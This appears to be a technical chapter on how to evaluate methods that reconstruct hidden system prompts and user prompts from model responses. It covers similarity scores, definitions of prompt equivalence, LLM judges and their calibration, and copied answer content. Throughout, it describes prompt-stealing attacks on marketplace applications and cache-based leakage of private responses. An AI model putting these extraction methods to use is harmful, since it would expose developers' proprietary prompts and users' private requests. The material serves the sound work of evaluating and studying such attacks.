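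| Text similarity | Response consistency | Example of a reconstruction | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "Name three risks of home solar panels in one sentence each." | Near-exact recovery |
| High | Low | "List three benefits of home solar panels in one sentence each." | One decisive word is wrong |
| Low | High | "Give me 3 dangers of rooftop photovoltaics, a sentence apiece." | Same request in other words |
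| Low | Low | "How do I clean a roof?" | Failed reconstruction |

When both scores are high, the main danger is a mistake that the test queries don't reveal. If a reconstructed system prompt has lost the "Never" from "Never offer refunds above 50 dollars", the responses will still match as long as no test user asks for a refund. For each rule, the evaluator should write at least one query whose response would change if the rule were missing or reversed.

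If the text score is high and the response score is low, the evaluator should first check how the original prompt scores when run again. If that score is also low, the model or its settings may have changed, or the responses may vary a lot. If it is normal, the evaluator should look at the few words that differ between the two prompts. Li and colleagues' example of a calendar agent shows why a better text measure may not help. The version that tells the agent to refuse every task has a BERTScore of 96.7, while the version with the right meaning in a different format has 86.5. The first calendar query in a re-run would probably show that this ranking is backwards.

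A low text score with a high response score has the widest range of explanations. The paraphrase in the table shares only two words with the original and has a word-level F1 of 0.19, so its low score reflects the limits of the text measure. An evaluator can recognise a case like this by reading the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is unreadable, it may be an evil twin, and the evaluator can delete words one at a time to see which ones the response depends on. If it states facts that also appear in the response, the high score may come from carried-over content. If it asks a different question on the same topic, like PTP's prompt about suppliers, the response measure is probably too lenient, in which case a control prompt on that topic will score nearly as high as the reconstruction.

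Two low scores usually mean that the method failed, but a reconstruction can score low on both and still breach someone's privacy, as "Maria Keller has epilepsy" would if the original prompt were the request for an insurance letter. The evaluator should also compare the regenerated responses with the observed response separately. If they match it well but match new responses to the original prompt badly, the observed response was probably unusual, and the method fitted its peculiarities. More observed responses would help in that case, but if the regenerated responses match neither, the method needs a different fix.

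## Deciding whether two prompts are equivalent

Several diagnoses in the previous section depend on whether two prompts ask for the same thing. A similarity score alone can't settle that, because the evaluator first has to decide which differences matter. A person or a model then applies that decision to every pair of prompts, and the choice of judge can change the results by tens of percentage points.

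### Exact definitions

Two prompts $p$ and $q$ are semantically equivalent if any response that fully satisfies one also fully satisfies the other. Formally, $A(p) = A(q)$, where $A(p)$ is the set of all responses that fully satisfy $p$. This definition doesn't involve a model, but careful readers may still disagree about whether a given response satisfies a prompt.

Functional equivalence concerns what one particular model does. Let $P(\cdot \mid p, c)$ be the distribution of the target model's responses to $p$ in the context $c$, which includes the settings, any earlier conversation and, for a system prompt, the user's query. Two prompts are exactly equivalent if their distributions are the same in every context that the evaluator cares about. Different prompts almost never meet that standard, so evaluators allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. One suitable measure, for a given context, is the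 total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \max_E \big| P(E \mid p) - P(E \mid q) \big|$$

Here $E$ can be any set of responses, such as all those that mention inverters. If the distance is at most 0.1, the probability of any such set differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two prompts.

Melamed and colleagues define functional similarity by the KL divergence, which they note also limits the total variation distance. With natural logarithms, the limit is $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{d_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 guarantees a distance of at most 0.1. A divergence of 2 or more guarantees nothing, because the distance can never exceed 1. Four of the five "evil twins" they present as their main examples have divergences above 2.

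Two prompts can be equivalent in one sense but not the other. Ye and colleagues mention "3-1" and "1+1", which are different requests but get the same response if the model writes only the result. Conversely, most readers would consider Acharyya and colleagues' two questions about R. A. Fisher the same, but the share of Llama-3's answers that were yes differed by 7.8 percentage points between them. The questions are therefore functionally equivalent at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05.

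### Why a tolerance does not produce classes

People usually expect equivalence to be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. A transitive relation that is also symmetric and holds between each prompt and itself sorts prompts into separate classes. Both exact definitions have these properties, but closeness within a tolerance is not transitive.

Suppose a model answers yes to three wordings of a question 50%, 58% and 66% of the time, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 10 points. The first wording is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first and third are 16 points apart. A longer chain can drift further, by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step. An evaluator should compare each paraphrase with the original prompt, never with another accepted paraphrase.

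In their definition, Suhail and colleagues accept any prompt whose responses fall within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of one observed response, so they compare prompts with a response and never with each other. If the measure behaves like an ordinary distance, the responses to two accepted prompts can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart. The set of accepted prompts also depends on the observed response. For the answer "50", both the question about the number of US states and the one about 100 minus 50 may qualify, but for "50 states" only the first does. Suhail and colleagues describe PTP's prompts as functionally equivalent to the originals, but membership of this set supports only the weaker claim that both prompts could account for the same response.

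### Hard cases

Small changes to the solar panel prompt, "List three risks of home solar panels in one sentence each", show where the definitions must be applied carefully. The last two columns give the results of applying the semantic definition in each direction.

| Change | New prompt | Do all responses that satisfy the original satisfy this one? | And the reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed direction | "List three benefits of home solar panels in one sentence each." | No | No |
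| Lost format rule | "List three risks of home solar panels." | Yes | No |
| Changed number | "List four risks of home solar panels in one sentence each." | No | No |
| Narrower scope | "List three financial risks of home solar panels in one sentence each." | No | Yes |
| Different language | "Nenne drei Risiken privater Solaranlagen in jeweils einem Satz." | Depends | Depends |

None of the first four is semantically equivalent to the original, but their effects on the model differ. Omitting the format rule changes nothing if the target model writes one sentence per item anyway. Changing the number of items affects every response. Adding a fourth item may barely change a response's embedding, so counting the items is a better test. The narrower scope might not show in a single response that lists three financial risks, but it would show over ten responses, because the original prompt also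 produces risks such as roof leaks.

A German translation of a prompt asks for the same information, but the model will probably answer it in German, so the two sets of responses would have almost no words in common. The prompts are equivalent only if the language of the response isn't part of the request. That language would matter to someone copying an application, but hardly at all to someone checking whether private facts have leaked.

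Real reconstructions contain the same kinds of error. In examples Ye and colleagues published from their method, Inv2A, one reconstruction dropped the number from "List 10 items that should be included in an emergency preparedness kit". Another changed a request for an email asking a travel agency for "their services" into a request for an email asking for a quote. A third changed a request for a database query that finds names starting with "A" to one that finds names containing "A", so a correct query for one prompt would return the wrong records for the other. A fourth added "in Python" to a programming task that named no language, which makes little difference if the model would have chosen Python anyway.

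Before looking at any results, an evaluator should write down how to treat each kind of change. Otherwise, two careful judges may still disagree.

### Asking a model to compare the prompts

The automatic method that needs the least compute is to have a model read the two prompts and predict whether they would produce similar outputs, without running them. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the original and reconstructed prompts and asked, "Are prompt A and prompt B likely to produce similar outputs?" It could answer YES, NO or UNCLEAR, and the score is the percentage of YES answers. They included UNCLEAR to reduce false positives.

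GPT-4o's answer predicts a closed-loop result without access to the target model. But the question doesn't specify which model will run the prompts, what users will ask it, or how similar the outputs have to be, so GPT-4o has to assume all three. Ye and colleagues used the same question without the UNCLEAR option, so a doubtful case that would have counted against a method in the earlier study might count in its favor in theirs.

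Their results for user prompts, averaged over eight datasets, show how much such a judge can differ from a text measure. The few-shot methods here use four worked examples.

| Method | BLEU | Cosine | Judged similar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inv2A | 41.8 | 82.1 | 74.5 |
| output2prompt | 35.3 | 77.1 | 59.5 |
| Few-shot, GPT-4o | 26.8 | 75.3 | 65.4 |
| logit2text | 21.5 | 49.8 | 13.4 |
| Few-shot, GPT-3.5 | 15.5 | 58.3 | 50.4 |

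On BLEU, output2prompt scores well above few-shot GPT-4o, but its judged score is lower. It has the higher BLEU on all eight datasets and the lower judged score on seven, so one unusual dataset doesn't explain the disagreement.

GPT-4o was judging prompts it had written, so it may have favoured them. Two other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Few-shot GPT-3.5 also had a lower BLEU score than logit2text but a much higher judged score, although GPT-3.5 may write in a style similar to GPT-4o's. On system prompts, output2prompt beat few-shot GPT-4o on the judged score as well, by 79.2% to 72.8%. The judge may have accepted fluent rewordings that BLEU penalises. Repeating the test with a judge from another developer would help separate these explanations.

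Sometimes the judge is clearly more useful than the text measure. On a dataset of mathematics questions, logit2text had a BLEU score of 63.5, but GPT-4o judged fewer than 1% of its reconstructed prompts similar to the originals. Two of the published example prompts open with the same sentence, which tells the model it is a mathematics assistant. If most of the dataset shares that opening, a method could get a high BLEU score by recovering it, even if it missed every question.

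Zhang and colleagues found a disagreement in the other direction when they fine-tuned output2prompt on 50 role-playing system prompts. On the remaining prompts from that collection, the average cosine similarity rose from 83.9 to 92.0, while the judged score fell from 77.2% to 54.5%. With about 100 test prompts, chance is unlikely to explain a fall this large. On prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, fine-tuning lowered both scores slightly. The judged score fell from 65.5% to 62.1%, a difference of one prompt out of 29.

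Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflict to noise in the judge. In one example, the original system prompt tells the model to act as a talent coach. The user names a job, and the model suggests what a curriculum for it should contain and what questions a candidate should be able to answer. Before fine-tuning, the reconstruction was a long product description with a cosine similarity of 85.7, and GPT-4o answered YES. After fine-tuning, it was a short prompt in the original's style with a cosine similarity of 94.6, and GPT-4o answered NO. When they ran all three prompts on the same query, the responses were very similar.

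However, that query asked for a frontend engineer's curriculum and two questions, so almost any system prompt would have led to a similar response. The fine-tuned reconstruction leaves out the curriculum and has the model provide details about the interview, which the user should provide, so GPT-4o's NO may have been right. The query "Frontend engineer" alone would have been a better test, because the model would have had to get the rest of the task from its system prompt.

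Zhang and colleagues also use the judged score to claim that output2prompt succeeds on new datasets more than 75% of the time, but only two of their eight results on new datasets exceed 75%. If the judge is as noisy as they believe, its scores can't establish a precise success rate, whether above or below 75%.

### Asking a model to grade a response

A model can instead read a response to the reconstructed prompt and grade how well that response answers the original prompt, as GPT-4 did for Melamed and colleagues' unreadable prompts. On their scale, 1 means the response doesn't answer the prompt at all, 2 means it gets the general idea, and 3 means it answers faithfully. Unlike a forecast, this method uses real output from the target model.

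When there is a middle grade, the choice of pass mark can change which model ranks higher. Of the responses that GPT-4 itself wrote, 62% got a 3 and 7% got a 2. For Mistral Medium, the figures were 54% and 30%. GPT-4 is therefore ahead if only a 3 passes, but Mistral Medium is ahead, by 84% to 69%, if a 2 also passes. Reporting the percentage for each of the three grades, as Melamed and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own pass mark.

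It is also hard to decide which responses deserve a 2. GPT-4's guess "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" omitted the original prompt's request for two ways, so a response to it might list six good methods. One grader could give that response a 3 for being correct and helpful, and another could give it a 2 for listing more than two methods.

Grading in one direction also can't establish equivalence. A response to "List three financial risks of home solar panels in one sentence each" fully answers the original prompt, so the narrower reconstruction would get a 3 every time. The evaluator should also grade responses to the original prompt against the reconstructed one. Most would fail because they would include risks that aren't financial.

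### Two-way entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two-way entailment applies the semantic definition directly by testing whether each prompt entails the other. Prompts are usually commands or questions rather than statements, so the evaluator first turns each one into a description of a satisfactory response, such as "The response lists three risks of home solar panels in one sentence each." A model then decides, in both directions, whether a response that fits one description must fit the other.

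The method takes two queries for each pair, one to test entailment in each direction. If the original entails the reconstruction but not the reverse, the reconstruction has lost a requirement. If only the reconstruction entails the original, it has added one. Candidate C adds a requirement because it names the three risks for the model to write about.

A single verdict is too coarse for a long system prompt, because one missing rule out of twelve would make the whole prompt fail. Testing each rule against the other prompt shows how many rules survived and how many are new. Entailment also doesn't measure how the model behaves, so it would pass two wordings of the Fisher question at any tolerance.

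### Asking people

People can rate prompts or responses, and they notice differences that a fixed question misses. Yang and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, ten with doctorates in information security and ten general users, to rate how similar the outputs of reconstructed prompts were to those of the originals, on a scale from 1 to 10. The study used 50 prompts from online marketplaces, and the volunteers did not know which method each output came from. PRSA received a higher median rating than the methods it was compared with.

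They also described the differences they saw, which is probably the more useful part. They most often mentioned differences in meaning, followed by style, format and detail. They also noticed that prompts from the simpler methods often included details of the example input, which led to irrelevant responses on new inputs.

A rating of 7 out of 10 is as hard to interpret as a cosine of 0.7. Adding a second run of the original prompt to the anonymised outputs would show what rating an exact reconstruction gets. Raters also see only a few responses, so they can't detect that 55% of responses are "yes" under one prompt and 95% under another.

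### The semantic reconstruction game

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, replace the single judgement with a series of smaller ones. They wanted to know whether a response really provides what someone asked for, including when the model should have refused. Their method is called the semantic reconstruction game:

1. A model reads only the response and writes the request that its content would answer. It leaves out anything that the response merely repeats or declines to provide. If nothing is left, the response fails.
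2. A model writes five decoys, which are requests similar to the original that ask for a different action, different information or a different outcome.
3. For each decoy, a model sees the original request together with the reconstruction and the decoy in random order. It picks the one that asks for the same thing as the original, or neither.
4. The response passes if the reconstruction wins more than half of the comparisons. An answer of "neither" counts as a win for the decoy.

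The option to abstain matters because, in a forced choice, a bad reconstruction wins whenever the decoy is worse. If the original asks for three risks of solar panels, "How do I clean solar panels?" and "List three benefits of solar panels" are both wrong, so neither should win.

An evaluator who already has a reconstructed prompt can skip the first step and compare it with decoys directly. The hard cases above would make good decoys, since each changes one requirement. The instructions would also need to change. Davis and colleagues tell the model to ignore the setting, role and persona unless they change the action or outcome, but the persona may be what someone wants to recover from a system prompt.

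Decoy quality affects the results. When Davis and colleagues replaced 40% of the words in each decoy with words from unrelated decoys, one judge model correctly passed 53% of the responses that fulfilled the request, up from 39%, and false passes rose from 5% to 7%. If its verdicts depended only on whether the reconstruction matched the original, worse decoys should have made no difference. The contrast between the two candidates evidently influences the verdict even when the model has the option to choose neither.

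#### Correcting the win rate

The win rate is not the share of reconstructions that are correct, because the judge sometimes rejects a correct one or accepts a wrong one. Let $q$ be the average win rate, $p_1$ the probability that a correct reconstruction wins a comparison, $p_0$ the probability that an incorrect one wins, and $x$ the share of reconstructions that are correct. Then

$$q = p_1 x + p_0 (1 - x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{q - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

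Davis and colleagues call this the calibration identity. It requires $p_1$ to be greater than $p_0$, since otherwise winning is no sign of being correct. Suppose reconstructions win 70% of comparisons overall, correct ones win 90%, and incorrect ones win 20%. The share of correct reconstructions is then (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 71%.

The corrected figure is close to the win rate here only by coincidence. Davis and colleagues estimated $p_1$ at 0.80 for a judge based on Qwen 3.5 and 0.58 for one based on Ministral 3. With empty reconstructions counted as losses, $p_0$ was 0.04 and 0.05, respectively. A win rate of 50% would mean that about 60% of reconstructions were correct with the first judge and about 85% with the second.

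The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates used in it. The 95% confidence interval for Ministral's $p_1$ runs from 0.50 to 0.66. That uncertainty alone would put the 85% anywhere from 73% to 100%. Davis and colleagues also used a model to decide which reconstructions were correct when they estimated these probabilities, so that model's mistakes affect the estimates. The identity corrects an average but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

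#### Changing the judge model

Davis and colleagues compared the game with a direct judge, which asks a model whether the response complies with the request. They used three judge models, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In the most extreme case, the success rate measured with the direct judge was 6%, 10% or 88%, depending on the model, a gap of 82 percentage points. With the game, it was 48%, 36% or 42%, a gap of 12 points. Over four such comparisons, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was 64 to 82 points for the direct judge and 12 to 28 for the game.

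These ranges overstate the effect of scoring alone. The judge model also guided the process that generated the responses, so each judge scored a different set.

Davis and colleagues' tests on responses labelled by people provide a cleaner comparison, because every judge scored the same set. People had marked 45% of 596 responses in one collection, HarmBench, as fulfilling the request. The error counts imply that, across the three judge models, direct judging passed 1%, 3% and 36% of the 596 responses, while the game passed 34%, 20% and 36%. The game's results again varied less between models, but their 16-point range is wider than the gap between many published methods. All three models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and larger judges may vary less.

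The game also passed too few responses with every judge, in large part because its first step often fails. Even for responses that people considered substantive answers, that step failed to recover the request in 28% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. Davis and colleagues accept these misses to avoid false positives. For someone evaluating a reconstruction, passing the game is therefore much stronger evidence than failing it.

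### Lenient verdicts

A judge can also call two texts equivalent when they aren't. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a model's responses from the traces they leave in a computer's cache, a small, fast memory. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each reconstruction was semantically equivalent to the true text.

The published examples include some surprising passes. One original text says that fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome share symptoms such as fatigue and sleep problems. Its reconstruction passed despite saying that cyanobacteria and fungi "do not always and everywhere" share them. Another passed despite replacing weight loss strategies with weight loss surgery. But a reconstruction that changed the subject from the heart benefits of moderate beer drinking to athletes' eating disorders failed, although its cosine similarity was 0.53, compared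 with 0.45 for the fibromyalgia example. The judge seems to have accepted partial matches in some cases and rejected them in others.

The verdicts also conflict with the embeddings on a larger scale. Weiss and colleagues tested eight combinations of hardware, software and target model on general and medical conversations. In all eight, the judge passed more of the medical reconstructions of full responses, but the average cosine similarity was higher for the general ones. These figures don't show which measure is right. The medical reconstructions may have kept the meaning in different words, or the judge may have passed them just because they were plausible medical answers.

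A partial match can support a privacy claim, since revealing that someone asked about chronic fatigue may do harm, but it doesn't make two prompts equivalent. An evaluator who wants to measure both privacy leakage and equivalence could have the judge label each pair "same request", "related request" or "different request", and report the share of each.

### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should compare its verdicts with human labels on pairs from the same evaluation. At least two people should label each pair independently, using the written rules for numbers, formats, scope and language, and without knowing which method made the reconstruction. A random sample may contain few difficult pairs, so it helps to label extra difficult ones and report their results separately.

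The labels are useful only if the people agree with each other. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $a$ is the share of pairs on which two people agree and $e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of pairs and each marks 80% as not equivalent, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, and kappa is 0.69. A low kappa usually means that the rules are unclear, and the two people should revise the rules and label a new set of pairs.

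The same warning applies to a judge's accuracy. Suppose that people label 100 pairs as equivalent and 100 as not, and that the judge passes 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. Its accuracy is 85%. If only 10% of the pairs in the full evaluation are equivalent, the judge will pass 9% of all pairs correctly and 18% by mistake, so the measured equivalence rate will be 27%. The calibration identity also works for this kind of judge. With $q$ as the share of pairs that pass, it gives the correct rate, (0.27 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.10. But $p_0$, the pass rate for pairs that aren't equivalent, is estimated from only 100 pairs. Its standard error is 0.04, and an error of that size would move the corrected rate by about 5 points. When few reconstructions are correct, most of the labelling effort should go into pairs that aren't equivalent.

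An evaluator comparing methods should estimate $p_1$ and $p_0$, the rates at which the judge passes correct and wrong prompts, separately for each method. Suppose two methods each get half their prompts right and the judge passes 90% of the correct prompts from both, but it passes 20% of the first method's wrong prompts and only 5% of the second's. The first method will score 55% and the second 47.5%. A judge that favours its own writing could change a ranking in this way, and averaging the rates over all methods would hide the difference.

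Human labels can also set the pass mark for a numerical score, as long as the evaluator checks the result on other pairs. Yang and colleagues had experts label some outputs as consistent or inconsistent, and used ChatGPT, which was about 95% accurate, to label the rest. They then tried combinations of thresholds for their three response scores, in steps of 0.05, and chose 0.60 for the BLEU-based score, 0.75 for syntax and 0.90 for structure. These thresholds reproduced 98.2% of the labels. Each threshold has 21 possible values, which gives 9,261 combinations, so the best one will match the labels somewhat better on the data used to choose it than on new data. If 5% of the labels are wrong, agreement with the correct labels could be as low as 93%. Choosing the thresholds on half of the labelled prompts and testing them on the other half, labelled entirely by people, would avoid both problems.

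## Reconstructed prompts that contain part of the answer

Suppose someone reconstructs a prompt by writing "Repeat the following text exactly:" and pasting in the observed response. Most models will comply, so the regenerated response will match the observed one almost perfectly, even though the reconstruction contains nothing from the original prompt. Few reconstructions go this far, but many include some carried-over content (material taken from the response), which can raise their scores in the same way.

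### Why copying raises the score

A reconstructed prompt can produce a response like the observed one by making the same request as the original or by supplying the response's content. A closed-loop score doesn't distinguish between these, and prompts that supply the content often score higher. In the solar panel example ("List three risks of home solar panels in one sentence each"), the noise floor is 0.40, so even a perfect reconstruction would score about 0.40 against the observed response. A prompt that quotes the response would score close to 1.

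If the model copies accurately, a prompt that quotes the answer also meets Suhail and colleagues' definition of a successful reconstruction at any tolerance. Their method, PTP, doesn't search for the closest match, but a method that did would rank this prompt above the original.

Other kinds of evaluation have the same weakness. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the example of asking a chatbot to repeat the first line of a Harry Potter book. If the prompt includes the line, a correct answer is no evidence that the model had memorised it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test in which models edit a document and then reverse the edit. A model that leaves the document unchanged would get a high score for restoring it, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 check whether each model had attempted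 the edit. An evaluator can similarly check what a reconstructed prompt leaves for the target model to work out.

Methods that re-run candidate prompts during their search have a direct incentive to copy. RPE, which works from five observed responses, runs each candidate once and measures the word overlap (ROUGE-1) between the output and each observed response. If these five scores are $r_1, \dots, r_5$, the candidate's score is

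$$s = \frac{\text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_5) + \max(r_1, \dots, r_5)}{2}$$

If any two responses to the original prompt have an overlap of 0.40, the original prompt scores 0.40. A candidate whose output reproduces one of the five responses word for word has a maximum of 1 and a mean of (1 + 4 × 0.40)/5, or 0.52, so it scores 0.76, the average of the two. Using the mean alone would shrink its lead but not remove it. Li and Klabjan added the maximum so that a promising candidate wouldn't score poorly because its output resembled only one of the responses, and they found that using either part alone led to worse prompts.

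RPE's revision step may add to the problem. The model lists the differences between a candidate prompt's output and the observed responses, then uses the list to revise the prompt. If the observed responses mention inverters and the candidate's output doesn't, the simplest revision is to mention inverters in the prompt.

Models also copy when no score rewards it. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a model wrote research proposals for its own further training while it could see reference material that wouldn't be available later. Without tags or instructions to prevent copying, every output referred to that material. Asking a model to reconstruct a prompt from a response it can see creates a similar situation.

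### From a stray detail to the full text

When a reconstructed prompt contains part of the answer, that part can determine a little or a lot of the new response. In these examples, the observed response names roof leaks, inverter failure and slow payback.

| Form | Reconstructed prompt | What the target model still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Stray detail | "List three risks of home solar panels, such as roof leaks, in one sentence each." | Two of the risks and the wording |
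| Narrowed topic | "List three repair and cost risks of home solar panels in one sentence each." | Risks from a smaller range, and the wording |
| User's input in a template | "List three risks of home solar panels in one sentence each", where the original had a slot for any product | Everything it chose before, but only for solar panels |
| Outline (Candidate C) | "Write that roof leaks, inverter failure and slow payback are risks of home solar panels, one sentence each." | Only the wording |
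| Full text | "Repeat the following text exactly:" and the response | Nothing |

The damage depends on the purpose of the reconstruction. A template that works only for solar panels is useless to someone who wants to copy an application, but it accurately shows an investigator what the user asked about. For the investigator, even the stray detail could be a serious error, because it suggests that the user brought up roof leaks.

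### When the response repeats the prompt

A reconstruction can also share words with the response because the response repeats the original prompt. Li and Klabjan observed that models tend to restate a mathematics problem while solving it, which makes the prompt easier to recover. RPE did better on their main test set than on a set of simpler everyday instructions, which they attribute to the 20 mathematics problems among the main set's 100 prompts. Refusals can also repeat the prompt. For example, "I can't help you write a fake invoice from a plumber" contains nearly the whole request.

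None of this is carried-over content, because the words were in the original prompt. An evaluator who counts the words shared by a reconstruction and the response should first exclude those that also occur in the original prompt. Otherwise, the most accurate reconstructions of mathematics problems would appear to copy the most from the response.

Responses that repeat the prompt can still make a method look better than it is, since copying a question is much easier than inferring an unstated one. To measure this, the evaluator can use the first sentence of each response as the guess and compute its text similarity to the original prompt. If these guesses score nearly as well as the method's on some group of prompts, the evaluator should report that group separately.

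### One response or several

In an example from Li and Klabjan, GPT-3.5 guessed a prompt about start-up ideas from a single response, and its guess included "customer service", "data analytics" and "cybersecurity", none of which were in the original. They suggest that a model with only one response gives too much weight to its details. With five responses, the guess left out "customer service" and "data analytics" and recovered more of the original, including the words "two", "AI" and "missions". They don't mention whether it also left out "cybersecurity". One example can't show how often a single response misleads the model in this way.

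If a detail appears in each response independently with probability $q$, it appears in all five with probability $q^5$. For a detail that the model mentions 30% of the time, this is 0.2%, so a reconstruction that keeps only what all five responses share will almost always leave it out. But for a detail that the model mentions 90% of the time, the probability is 59%, so the answers the model gives most often can still end up in the reconstructed prompt.

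Extra responses don't help if they are all the same. In another of Li and Klabjan's examples, the original system prompt tells the model to act as an artist who uses keyboard characters to draw whatever object the user names, without explaining the drawing. RPE worked from five identical drawings of a cat. Its reconstruction asks the model to generate "the following ASCII art of a cat" and then includes the drawing.

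Li and Klabjan treat this as a success because RPE produced a coherent sentence, while output2prompt produced strings that weren't language. They acknowledge that RPE has room for improvement when responses contain so little information. But the reconstruction omits the instructions about the artist's role and the ban on explanations. It would do very well in a closed-loop test with the same query, but asking for a dog would reveal the problem.

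### User input left in a template

Templates and system prompts have to work with many inputs, so any trace of one input in the reconstruction is a fault. Yang and colleagues, who developed the prompt-stealing method PRSA, give the example of a template for advertising copy about any product. It specifies informal language, an attractive title, emojis and tags. Given the input "Mobile Phone" and the response the template produced, GPT-3.5 guessed "Create an engaging advertising copy for a 'Mobile Phone'." Another guess included the phrase "high-end smartphone", which adds a claim about quality that was in neither the template nor the input. Telling the model not to make the prompt specific to the input didn't solve the problem.

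PRSA therefore prunes its guesses in four steps:

1. A program that labels parts of speech picks out the nouns in the user's input.
2. The program compares every word of the reconstructed prompt with these nouns, using embeddings from word2vec, an older model. Words with a cosine similarity above a threshold become candidates for removal, ranked from most to least similar.
3. The program replaces the highest-ranked candidates with the placeholder "{}", runs the resulting prompt and measures how similar the output is to the observed response. It repeats this with different numbers of candidates removed, up to a set fraction of the list.
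4. It keeps the version with the most similar output.

Yang and colleagues call the third step a selective beam search, but the algorithm only decides how many candidates to remove from the top of the ranked list, so it can't remove the second and keep the first. Results were best when it could remove up to about 60% of the list. Above 70%, performance dropped noticeably because the prompts lost too much of their meaning.

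The third step can show that the pruning has removed too much, but hardly ever that it has removed too little. It compares outputs with the observed response, which was about a mobile phone, so a template that still mentions phones will do about as well as one that doesn't. A second example with a different input would reveal both errors, but a marketplace usually displays only one example.

The published results are uneven. Pruning the advertising template gave a clean "Create copywriting for {}", followed by the style rules. A template for business emails became "Write a formal email {} a potential partner {} industry", which lacks some small words as well as the name of the industry. A capable model can probably fill such gaps.

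An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, shows how much pruning matters. Before pruning, PRSA examines public prompts from the same category to find which features, such as tone or structure, first guesses tend to miss, and then directs the model to those features. Yang and colleagues tested PRSA without this guidance, with handwritten guidance, and without pruning, using prompts from six marketplace categories. The response scores are normalised as described earlier, so a score of 1 means that the regenerated responses are as close to the originals as the originals are to each other.

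| Model | Version | BLEU-based score | Syntax | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain guess | 0.395 | 0.690 | 0.832 |
| GPT-3.5 | PRSA without category guidance | 0.576 | 0.786 | 0.847 |
| GPT-3.5 | PRSA without pruning | 0.480 | 0.869 | 0.913 |
| GPT-3.5 | PRSA with handwritten guidance | 0.561 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| GPT-3.5 | Full PRSA | 0.748 | 0.888 | 0.934 |
| GPT-4 | Plain guess | 0.503 | 0.730 | 0.875 |
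| GPT-4 | PRSA without category guidance | 0.690 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| GPT-4 | PRSA without pruning | 0.497 | 0.861 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4 | PRSA with handwritten guidance | 0.645 | 0.788 | 0.872 |
| GPT-4 | Full PRSA | 0.798 | 0.885 | 0.923 |

Without pruning, the BLEU-based score falls by 36% with GPT-3.5 and 38% with GPT-4, while the syntax and structure scores fall by less than 3%. An evaluator who used only those two scores would have missed almost all of the problem. The unpruned prompts may produce text of the right kind about the wrong product, which would explain the difference.

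With GPT-4, category guidance without pruning does no better than a plain guess on the BLEU-based score (0.497 against 0.503). With pruning, the same guidance raises the score from 0.690 to 0.798. This is probably because more detailed guesses also include more details from the example, which cancel out the benefit until pruning removes them.

PRSA also does better with more inputs. On 50 applications from OpenAI's GPT Store, it succeeded on 30% with GPT-3.5 and 36% with GPT-4 when it had the response to one input. With three or more inputs, the rates levelled off at about 46% and 48%. Most of the improvement was in what Yang and colleagues call semantic similarity, the score that pruning also affects most. Having several inputs may make it easier to identify which words belong to the template, but it also provides more information of every other kind.

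### Instructions written backwards from texts

Developers of language models also make training data by writing prompts from responses. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) describes instruction backtranslation, in which a model learns to generate an instruction for a given text and then generates instructions for texts from the web. Another model rates each pair of instruction and text from 1 to 5, and the developers keep only those rated 5. A high rating for fit doesn't rule out carried-over content, because an instruction that contains half the text can fit it very well.

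Some developers deliberately copy information from the response into the prompt. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (2024) generates constraints from existing pairs of instructions and responses. If a response has three sentences, for example, the constraint "Use exactly three sentences" can be added to its instruction. This is reasonable for training, where all that matters is that the response satisfies the instruction. But a reconstruction has to recover what the user asked for, and the user may never have mentioned the number of sentences. A model trained on such data might add similar constraints to its reconstructions.

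In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) had to prevent this kind of leakage while developing guidelines to help people write clearer prompts. To test a guideline, they gave one model the correct answer and had it rewrite a vague request, then had a second model solve the task using only the rewritten prompt. The first model could have made any guideline look good by putting the answer in the prompt, so they measured how much of the answer it copied. Their measure also works for reconstructed prompts.

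### Testing on fresh responses

The most direct test for carried-over content is to compare the regenerated responses with fresh responses to the original prompt that the person or program making the reconstruction never saw. The evaluator can generate these after the reconstruction is finished. Invented scores for the solar panel prompts show what to look for:

| Prompt | Similarity to the observed response | Similarity to fresh responses | Similarity among its own responses |
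|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Candidate A ("What are the downsides of home solar panels?") | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Candidate C (the outline) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Candidate C's score of 0.62 on the observed response is suspiciously high, because it is 1.55 times the noise floor of 0.40, which is what the original prompt would get on average. On fresh responses, Candidate C scores 0.25, or 0.63 times the noise floor, because the original prompt often leads to responses about other risks, such as fire or storm damage, that Candidate C never produces. Candidate A scored much lower than Candidate C on the observed response but scores slightly higher on fresh ones.

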